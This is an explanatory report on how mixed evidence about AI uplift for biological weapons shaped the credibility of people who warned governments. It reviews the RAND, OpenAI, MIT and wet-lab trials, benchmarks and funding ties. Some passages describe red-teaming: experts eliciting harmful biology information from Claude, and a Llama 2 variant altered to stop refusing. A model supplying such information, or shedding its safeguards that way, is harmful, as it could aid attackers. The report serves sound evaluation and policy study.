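# How Mixed Evidence on AI and Biological Weapons Affected the Credibility of Those Who Warned Governments

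## What biological uplift means and how it is tested

Biological uplift is how much better a person can do a biological task with AI than with other means, such as the internet. It became a matter for governments in 2023, when researchers and the heads of AI companies told officials that chatbots could soon help people make biological weapons. The first controlled studies, by RAND and OpenAI in January 2024, found little measurable help, and opponents of AI regulation used the thin evidence against the warnings. In 2025 the leading developers switched on stronger biological safeguards anyway, because they could no longer rule out the danger. Results were still mixed in two trials that appeared in February 2026. People with chatbots did far better than people without them on written biology problems in one trial, but no better on the main measure of laboratory work in the other.

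Whether any of this should embarrass a briefer depends on exactly what they claimed and what the tests can measure. A briefer here is a person who presents a risk to officials, in testimony, a private meeting or a written report.

### Uplift and marginal risk

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always support. The comparison used to measure uplift is a larger difficulty than the word itself.

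Suppose three hundred people without laboratory training are split into three equal groups, and each person writes a plan for growing a harmless yeast. Five people write a workable plan in the group with only pencil and paper, compared with 40 in the group with the internet and 44 in the group with the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot group produces almost nine times as many workable plans as the pencil-and-paper group, but only four more than the internet group, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. For most policy questions, the internet group is the right comparison, since a would-be attacker already has the internet.

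Marginal risk applies the same idea to society. It is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the concept central to the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. A language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, they noted, but the same information is on the public internet, so the model's answer alone does not show that it adds risk. They wanted a misuse study to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies, including one on biosecurity, and found that six did not do all of this. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

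Uplift can rise while marginal risk hardly changes. A chatbot might double the number of people who can complete one step, but other defences might stop nearly all of them at the next. Or the people who gain the ability might not want to hurt anyone. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

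The choice of baseline can also make the technology look safer than it is. If testers compare each new model only with the previous one, every release may add little uplift while the total keeps growing.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to show an official is a demonstration. The briefer types questions into a chatbot, or brings a transcript, and the official reads the answers. This can prove that a model will produce a certain kind of information and that its safeguards did not prevent it, but it cannot prove uplift. There is no comparison group, and the person who chose the questions usually knows far more than a novice, meaning a participant with little or no laboratory training in biology. Sceptics objected early on that search engines already offered the same knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models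 for biological risk, told Transformer that one synthesised answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". He may well be right, but this is a hypothesis about novices that a demonstration does not test.

Question benchmarks test the model itself. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Benchmarks are the best evidence of a trend because researchers can rerun them on every new model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in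 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%.

But experts write the test questions in technical language, and a novice attacker may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On the same virology test, novices working with chatbots scored 28%, about half of what the models scored alone. The novices used older models than the ones with the highest scores, so part of the gap may reflect the difference in models. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a new 100-task benchmark in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* and conceded that existing benchmarks, which are built around images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

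An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not on the same task. Most trials so far have used in silico tasks, which are biological work done on a computer or on paper, such as answering questions or writing a plan. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on the hardest problems and found that those with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. This is uplift in the strict sense, but it is uplift in reading, reasoning and planning, and a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two trials of January 2024, which had found little effect, measured planning and access to information but drew conclusions about making a weapon.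 The objection applies equally to a large positive result.

Wet-lab trials test people on hands-on laboratory work with biological materials. The largest public one is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In that trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use chatbots. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76.

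This is the closest public research has come to the real question, but it does not fully answer it. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, left out the acquisition of materials, and let participants do the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. Wet-lab trials are also slow. Participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out the following February. Other laboratory evidence points the opposite way. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times likelier to write a feasible protocol for one difficult virological procedure with models than with the internet alone, and that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The second finding, as quoted, does not show uplift because it gives no comparison with novices who had only the internet.

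None of these methods tests a whole attack. They concentrate on producing a pathogen and cover much less of the operational side, and no experiment can recruit people who intend to carry out an attack. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with single steps may not amount to much, because seven steps in sequence, each with a 50% chance of working, would all succeed less than 1% of the time. The same calculation can also show a large relative gain. If AI raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the chance of completing the chain would rise from 0.8% to about 4.6%. A briefer could truthfully report either that AI had increased the chance of success nearly sixfold or that the attempt would almost certainly fail. The calculation also assumes one try per step, but a patient person can try again.

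### "We found no effect" and "there is no effect"

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups, which does not prove that no difference exists. It is stronger evidence against an effect of a given size when the study has more statistical power, which is the chance of detecting that effect if it is real. Adding participants raises power, but very low success rates reduce it, because when only a handful of people succeed in either group, luck can account for most of the difference.

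Hong and colleagues planned their trial for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. They calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no effect in its main result, but this does not show that chatbots have no effect.

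The result does, however, make a very large benefit, such as a tenfold gain, unlikely. The data are compatible with a success rate among chatbot users anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reported "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as strong a claim as the data allow. The trial counts against anyone who had told officials that a mid-2025 chatbot would turn novices into competent virologists, but not against anyone who had predicted a modest boost.

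Walsh noted that with many more participants, the same differences in score in the January 2024 trials could have been statistically significant. They would still have been small, though, and statistical significance does not show that a difference is large enough to be dangerous.

Trials can also be biased in ways that a larger sample would not fix. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report such tests, warns that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, so an "internet only" group may receive AI help unintentionally. Participants may also use chatbots after hours or talk to one another. These problems make the groups more alike and a null result more likely. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using them occasionally. Bias in the other direction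 is also possible, because participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

The same standard calls for developers to state what a trial has the power to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do. Its premise is that regulators are not currently making a yes-or-no decision based on one trial. This approach seems sensible for learning about chatbots, but it is less useful to a legislator who has to vote on a bill.

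### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work demands, and argues that people acquire such knowledge through hands-on mentorship. Many biosecurity scholars regard the need for it as a main reason why biological weapons are rare and why well-funded programmes have struggled. If they are right, a chatbot that gives flawless instructions removes only a lesser obstacle. The tacit knowledge barrier need not be permanent, though. Revill and Jefferson (2023), who discuss information and communications technology in general, argue that such technology has partly eroded the barrier, although they also hold that the bioterrorism debate often neglects tacit knowledge.

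A newer objection is that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too much. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay SecureBio published in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish basic manual technique from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think people can acquire the technique in days or weeks, while the judgment takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but deny that an attacker would always need it.

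The results of the wet-lab trial partly support both camps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, as one would expect if people learn technique by watching. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, and participants did much better at it than predicted, even without chatbots. The chatbot group also came closest to a significant lead on this task (69% against 55%).

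In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrates on one task that began with choosing components and a method, a step that required analysis but no manual skill. Only 29 people in the chatbot group chose correctly, compared with the 56 implied by the original coding, and 12 of the 29 went on to succeed. Hands-on success could therefore have been as high as 41%, though this is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. This matters for forecasts because better models can remove bad advice, but it is much less clear that they can give novices manual skill.

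### What a briefer claims, and why anyone believes it

The claim that "AI could help people make biological weapons" can mean that models help now, that they will help soon, or that nobody can rule out the danger. Different evidence is relevant to each meaning, but people briefing governments have not always distinguished between them.

That models help now is a claim about existing products. A trial of those products with enough power can count against it directly.

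The claim that AI models will soon help novices is a forecast, and a null result with an older model does not refute it. The forecast would be wrong if the models still lacked the predicted ability by the stated date, if progress on the relevant tasks stalled, or if the obstacle turned out to be something better text cannot fix. A forecast that says only "soon" cannot be proved wrong, so officials have reason to give it less weight. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, which gives the forecast some support. A new trial is needed to show whether novices would now succeed.

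The claim that nobody can rule out the danger is about the state of the evidence. Hindustan Times cites it as the reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increased their precautions in 2025, the year Anthropic first applied the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and OpenAI began to treat models as having "High capability" in biology. A weak null result does not undermine the claim, because a trial that would usually miss a doubling rules out little. Only strong negative evidence would undermine it, or an argument that the standard is so loose that no evidence could ever meet it. The claim's weakness is that people can misunderstand it. An official who takes "we cannot rule it out" to mean "this is happening" may feel deceived after the next null result, although the briefer said nothing false.

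Officials also judge the credibility of the person briefing them, which depends on competence (whether the briefer is in a position to know) and motive (whether officials trust the briefer's reasons for speaking). A failed forecast counts against the briefer's competence, but it harms trust in their motives only if officials come to think the error served the briefer's interests.

Expertise and independence can conflict, because the people who know the models best often work for the companies that sell them. Walsh warned that a perceived conflict of interest would linger wherever AI companies funded their own studies, and that funding non-profits or universities does not by itself give them access to unreleased models. He also gave an example from inside government, where employees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had reportedly objected when Paul Christiano, a former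 OpenAI researcher, took a leadership role at its AI Safety Institute. In Walsh's account, they feared that his beliefs about catastrophic risk would compromise the agency's objectivity, and their complaint did not concern his technical ability.

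## The 2023 briefings and the first objections to them

### Casagrande's box

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into an office building next to the White House. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. He told the officials he had come to brief that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with this scene. The blurb for a Bloomberg News podcast episode on the same story, *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, calls it a stunt that alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger.

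The briefing was memorable but was weak evidence of uplift because, like any demonstration, it had no comparison group, and because Casagrande was an experienced biochemist, not a novice. The tubes showed that someone with his expertise could collect the ingredients. The recipe, if accurate, showed that a chatbot would supply that kind of information, which was useful to any official who had assumed it would refuse.

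Casagrande's opinion rested on more than one demonstration. He was managing director of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm that Anthropic hired to spend more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of its chatbot, Claude. Matsakis reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that the results had worried Casagrande and his team of biologists. He told her the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science.

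Few people were better placed to judge what a chatbot knew about biology. His independence is harder to assess because Anthropic was paying his firm, and it is unclear how that might have biased him. Calling a client's product dangerous is not a usual way to promote it, although a sceptic could reply that the finding was useful to a company asking for regulation.

In February 2026, a commentary in *TIME* from RAND, the American policy research organisation, retold the story and added that the chatbot had also offered advice on carrying out an attack. It said the box showed security officials how rapidly AI "had collapsed the barriers" to engineering biological weapons. The largest public wet-lab trial reported its null result in the same month. The box was never proof that the barriers had fallen, but policymakers were still hearing the anecdote as if it were.

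### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most exact public forecast of 2023 on 25 July, three months after Casagrande's briefing, when he appeared before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, lists three Democrats and two Republicans present at the start, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in the chair.

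*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) was fairly restrained about existing models. Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm depend on specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply this knowledge, and had found that current systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He called these findings the "first, nascent signs of risk".

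He then extrapolated from the systems of the day to those Anthropic expected "in 2-3 years", and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards were in place by then. Many more people could then have the technical capability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026.

Amodei's forecast was conditional and described a risk. He did not predict an attack, nor did he predict that a chatbot on sale in 2025 would help anyone build a weapon, since a company might have added guardrails by then. The forecast is therefore difficult to check from outside, because if developers add safeguards and nothing happens, it could have been right or wrong. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, two months before the forecast period began. A developer can check the forecast internally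 by testing a model before adding the safeguards.

The spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, also omitted the condition about guardrails. It went directly from the missing pieces to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", whereas the written text mentioned only people gaining the technical capability. Senators who only listened would have come away with a somewhat different claim from those who read the document.

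Amodei described going from "some of these steps" to "all the missing pieces" as a straightforward extrapolation and gave figures for part of it. He wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient annually. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. This is a forecast of the resources that go into a model, and the testimony contains no measurements of how much help with biology those resources produce.

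Amodei said openly that he was describing the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and he offered a fuller private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He added that Anthropic had already briefed officials in the US government and people at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Anthropic had good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of which dangerous steps a model can fill in would be useful to an attacker. But the secrecy left the public with only Anthropic's interpretation of its own data and Amodei's account of how others had reacted in private.

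Without naming any dangerous steps, Anthropic could have published important facts such as how many people took part, how it scored the answers, and whether anyone had tried to find the same information with a search engine. Researchers have since published this kind of information about their trials.

Amodei wanted Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, especially for national security risks such as the misuse of biology. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the testing, and conceded that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was at an early stage and asked them to fund it. People who cite the testimony as an example of alarmism tend to leave out this request for better evidence.

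Senators from both parties expressed alarm at the hearing, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

### The evidence that the public could read

The best-known study outside Anthropic was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students and instructors without graduate training in the sciences worked in three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour to ask a range of chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The paper draws on the groups' reports of what they found.

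The chatbots supplied information on several stages of the process, mostly without refusing. The researchers concluded in the abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". Later in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. In the methods section, they called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The students had also heard experts lecture on deliberate pandemics beforehand, so they were not typical members of the public.

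It is hard to say what the chatbots contributed, because there was no internet-only group and the participants could use search engines on their own devices during the hour.

The second MIT study, published in October, was more elaborate. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed as openly malicious users and spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One version had its normal safeguards, and developers had altered the other so that it would no longer refuse. The standard version almost always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried to, and all but one participant found the altered version much more useful.

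None of the 17 obtained enough information to succeed, although one came very close. The researchers still concluded that releasing future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how well the developer had safeguarded those models.

The study does support part of this. It is good evidence that safeguards on an open-weight model depend on the goodwill of whoever downloads it, and that finding doesn't require an internet-only group. But all participants could search the web whenever they liked, and no group worked with the web alone, so comparing the two versions of the model could measure the effect of the safeguards but not biological uplift.

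RAND's was the only public study available to officials by the end of October 2023 that had an internet-only control group. In an interim report that month, RAND's researchers described an exercise in which teams played attackers and wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. They reported that the chatbots had so far not produced explicit instructions for making a weapon, but had given guidance that could help in planning an attack. They left open whether this guidance went beyond what was already online. The comparison that could answer that question was not published until the final report in January 2024.

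### Officials act before the comparison arrives

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about six months after Casagrande's visit. It required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the order itself listed which results the companies had to include, and first on the list were those of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. The reporting duty began at 10²⁶ computing operations for most models, but at 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

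Biden also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He told the Department of Defense to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it.

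Much of this was a way to learn more, since the assessments and test reports would help show, at modest cost, whether the warnings were wrong. The screening rule made sense even if chatbots added no risk, because it also covers people who have never used one. The speed of the order is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that officials accepted an unproven claim uncritically. Still, they took the claim seriously enough to build it into federal policy before anyone had published a controlled result.

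Bloomberg's account credits Casagrande with alerting officials to the risk. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also claimed some influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". People who brief governments have reasons to overstate their effect, and no public record shows how much either man contributed.

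Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She argued that harms already happening, such as an elderly man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, deserved attention too. Unlike Amodei's forecast, her remark about bioweapons gave no time frame and no condition about safeguards. Speeches often omit such details, but a listener could easily have mistaken a hedged forecast for a description of something that already existed.

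### Tacit knowledge and the scholars of weapons programmes

Matsakis surveyed the debate two weeks later and found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the arguments of specialists in those weapons. One such specialist, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She told Matsakis that people tend to imagine a new technology will develop in a straight line and to forget "the challenges and the contingencies of the people using them".

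She had concluded from her research that each stage of making a biological weapon needs different, highly trained experts, including specialists in the exact type of pathogen. She thought AI might one day replace some of their work, but could not replace hands-on laboratory experience, which matters especially in biology because living material is so fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that nobody can predict how a released pathogen will behave in a human population. Even after years of intense study, virologists could not do this reliably for new strains of the virus that causes COVID-19.

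Casagrande replied that the models were improving very fast and already knew more science than he had expected. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept all of this, and it does not really answer her objection, which was about what people can physically do in a laboratory after reading a good answer. A better reply would have been that a chatbot might prevent laboratory failures caused by bad decisions, but nobody had tested this in 2023.

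Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists took a position between them. He told Matsakis that an AI tool tuned for biology might pose a higher risk than a general chatbot, but that the physical work would remain very difficult.

Matsakis concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. She also recalled an earlier panic. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet, and Congress eventually passed a narrow law that seems to have had little effect. She recognised that the comparison has limits. Homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people by then, while AI-assisted biological weapons were hypothetical. That made the AI warning easier to doubt, although it is hard to justify waiting for a first case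 when the harm could be a pandemic.

### An audit of the footnotes

A more damaging criticism came from an anonymous blogger who writes as 1a3orn. In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from the autumn of 2023, 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk that they could find in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a respected policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, citing biological weapons as one reason.

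1a3orn set two tests for the evidence. It should show that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what prevents people from making weapons. The first is a test of marginal risk. The second is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that even a perfect source of information removes only a small part of the difficulty if information is only a small part of it.

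None of the citations passed this test. Several were background papers on what language models could do in chemistry. One was an overview whose author described the risks as "still largely speculative" and said it was an open question how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching dangerous topics. The policy paper nevertheless cited it for the claim that advanced models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. The only experiment on the subject was the MIT classroom exercise, which other policy documents also cited. An official who read three or four of these documents might have thought that several lines of research agreed, when much of the support came from a single exercise in which about ten people used chatbots for an hour.

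1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements as the best evidence of the set. In a July 2023 blog post, the company had directly addressed marginal risk, claiming that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone. It judged the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that without safeguards the risk might become real within two to three years. 1a3orn accepted this as "more than zero evidence" but wanted to know what "small" meant, how sure Anthropic was, and whether its experts had spent another 150 hours looking for the same information online.

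Anthropic judged that the effect was small in 2023, so a trial of 2023 models that found little or no uplift would have been roughly what it expected. The company was warning about the trend, the part of its case for which it published the least evidence. Its blog post mentions "indications that the models are more capable as they get larger" but gives no figures.

Gopal and colleagues had an answer to the search-engine objection, and 1a3orn quoted it in full. They claimed that models simplify what is already available, save people from searching many pages, and help them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that this ease changes behaviour. They did not claim that models provide information "that is otherwise unattainable". Their argument is plausible, and most people who use chatbots at work would recognise it. But it is also a claim about uplift, which an internet-only group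 would have tested. 1a3orn pointed out that someone could have written the same paragraph about Google replacing printed journals, and that few people would have banned search engines because of it.

The audit also had faults. 1a3orn described the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, and commenters replied that it did not recommend banning existing ones. As a footnote in the paper confirms, it claimed that developers should assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back if the risks outweighed the benefits, which is a much weaker demand than a ban and needs less evidence. One commenter complained that defenders of open models kept attacking a claim about current systems that nobody serious was making. Another replied that there was confusion on both sides, because one of the researchers behind the October MIT study had recently suggested that the release of Llama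 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth.

1a3orn also believed, based on a handful of searches, that most of the alarming information was easy to find online. But a well-informed person knows what to search for, so finding it quickly doesn't show that a novice could. Casagrande's demonstration had the same weakness, though it supported the opposite conclusion. The critics had no more evidence about novices using search engines than the briefers had about novices using chatbots.

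1a3orn went too far in claiming that, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, nothing in the chain of research could have produced a reassuring answer. If the MIT students had spent their hour collecting nonsense, that would have been decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 offered little help. But the study had no control group, so its alarming result could not measure uplift, which is what the papers citing it used it for. A commenter who otherwise defended concern about future models agreed that the existing papers lacked the controlled experiments needed to learn much either way.

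### The money behind the warnings

1a3orn also traced the funding. By their count, Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good), had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom paper's authors worked. It had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and $77,000 to the hedged overview's author. 1a3orn suggested that either a well-meaning funder had paid for experiments that happened to lack the crucial control group, or it had paid for research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. They allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

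Politico had reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in government that October. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings for *Fortune*. The foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and others worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State. A fellow in the office of Blumenthal, who had chaired Amodei's hearing, had come directly from OpenAI.

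Many of Politico's sources called this arrangement a conflict of interest, though it was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the federal government. Critics also feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies sooner.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy gave a milder description of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places such fellows and whose first funder was Open Philanthropy. Its founders wanted to bring technical experts into a government that was short of them, and most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. The Washington Examiner reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it improper for the fellows to work on policies in which their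 funder had an interest. Both descriptions can be true, since Congress needed the expertise and one foundation was supplying much of it.

RAND also had ties to the network. Its chief executive, Matheny, had sat on Horizon's advisory board and, according to VentureBeat, was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so he did not stand to gain from its sales. But RAND was running the only public study with a proper control group, and that study would help to test Anthropic's warnings. Policy specialists later told VentureBeat they were deeply concerned about the whole network's reach, though some acknowledged that risks beyond the short term belonged in the debate.

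The funding has no direct bearing on whether the warnings were true. A foundation that believes pandemics are a grave danger will fund people who study them, and some of them will find danger because it is there. The critics did not show that money had changed a result. The funding matters more for how officials should count their sources. If a researcher, the policy writer who cites the research and the staffer who summarises both for a senator all depend on the same foundation, the senator has heard something closer to one opinion than three, even if all three people are honest and right.

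Self-interest explains Amodei's testimony less convincingly than some critics assumed. He asked for compulsory tests that Anthropic's own models might fail, and he said publicly that the tests might slow the industry down. The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can sometimes meet such requirements more easily than small rivals. But outsiders could not determine his motives, and the missing data would have been a problem even if he had had no stake in the outcome.

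### The letter from the House Science Committee

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were the chairman, Frank Lucas; the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren; and the leaders from both parties of two subcommittees (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

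Six House lawmakers wrote about NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which would be able to award grants to outside organisations. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported that they praised NIST's work but said the state of AI safety research made its job harder. They said that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after criticism by subject-matter experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope, categories and definitions. They did not want public money to go to research that used invalid evaluation methods or was shielded by corporate secrecy, and they asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would choose its grantees.

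The letter is a judgment on AI safety research in general and does not assess whether chatbots could help people make biological weapons, so it is a misuse to cite it as a finding against that claim. But its complaints fit the biological evidence rather well. Policy papers were citing one another and a single classroom exercise, scholars of weapons programmes felt that AI researchers were ignoring them, and a company held the strongest data internally.

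The committee had also heard from people who were not critics. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the record of a hearing on 22 June 2023, lists Matheny as the first witness, and Lofgren said there that AI regulation might be necessary. Politico reported that one of the Open Philanthropy-funded fellows was working for the committee. These legislators wanted NIST to succeed at AI safety but doubted that the field's research was yet good enough to fund without close checks. Briefers would find their doubts harder to dismiss than those of people who opposed regulation in any case. RAND's final report, due the following month, would be the first chance to answer those doubts with a controlled comparison.

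## The RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024

RAND published its final report on 25 January 2024, and OpenAI published a larger trial six days later. Both trials compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. Both used models from 2023, and participants gave written answers and did no laboratory work.

Both trials involved Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm whose managing director, Rocco Casagrande, had carried the box of test tubes to the officials' building in April 2023. The firm supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of the eight judges. It also wrote and marked OpenAI's tasks, and Casagrande co-wrote the OpenAI paper. Whether or not the box was good evidence, he later helped to run tests that could have embarrassed him, which counts in favour of his good faith.

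### RAND's fifteen teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three play attackers and write plans. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe, a radical domestic group seeking attention for its cause, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for another country's conventional campaign.

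Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots, A or B. RAND assigned these 12 main teams at random and gave each seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours of work per member. It aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

Four judges with expertise in biology and four with expertise in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss them, and then gave final scores. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans, since scores of 5 and 1 combine to about 2.2, while two scores of 3 combine to 3. This is sensible because an attacker would need both halves of the plan to work.

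| Combined score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team wrote a plan the judges considered satisfactory, which required a score of about 7.

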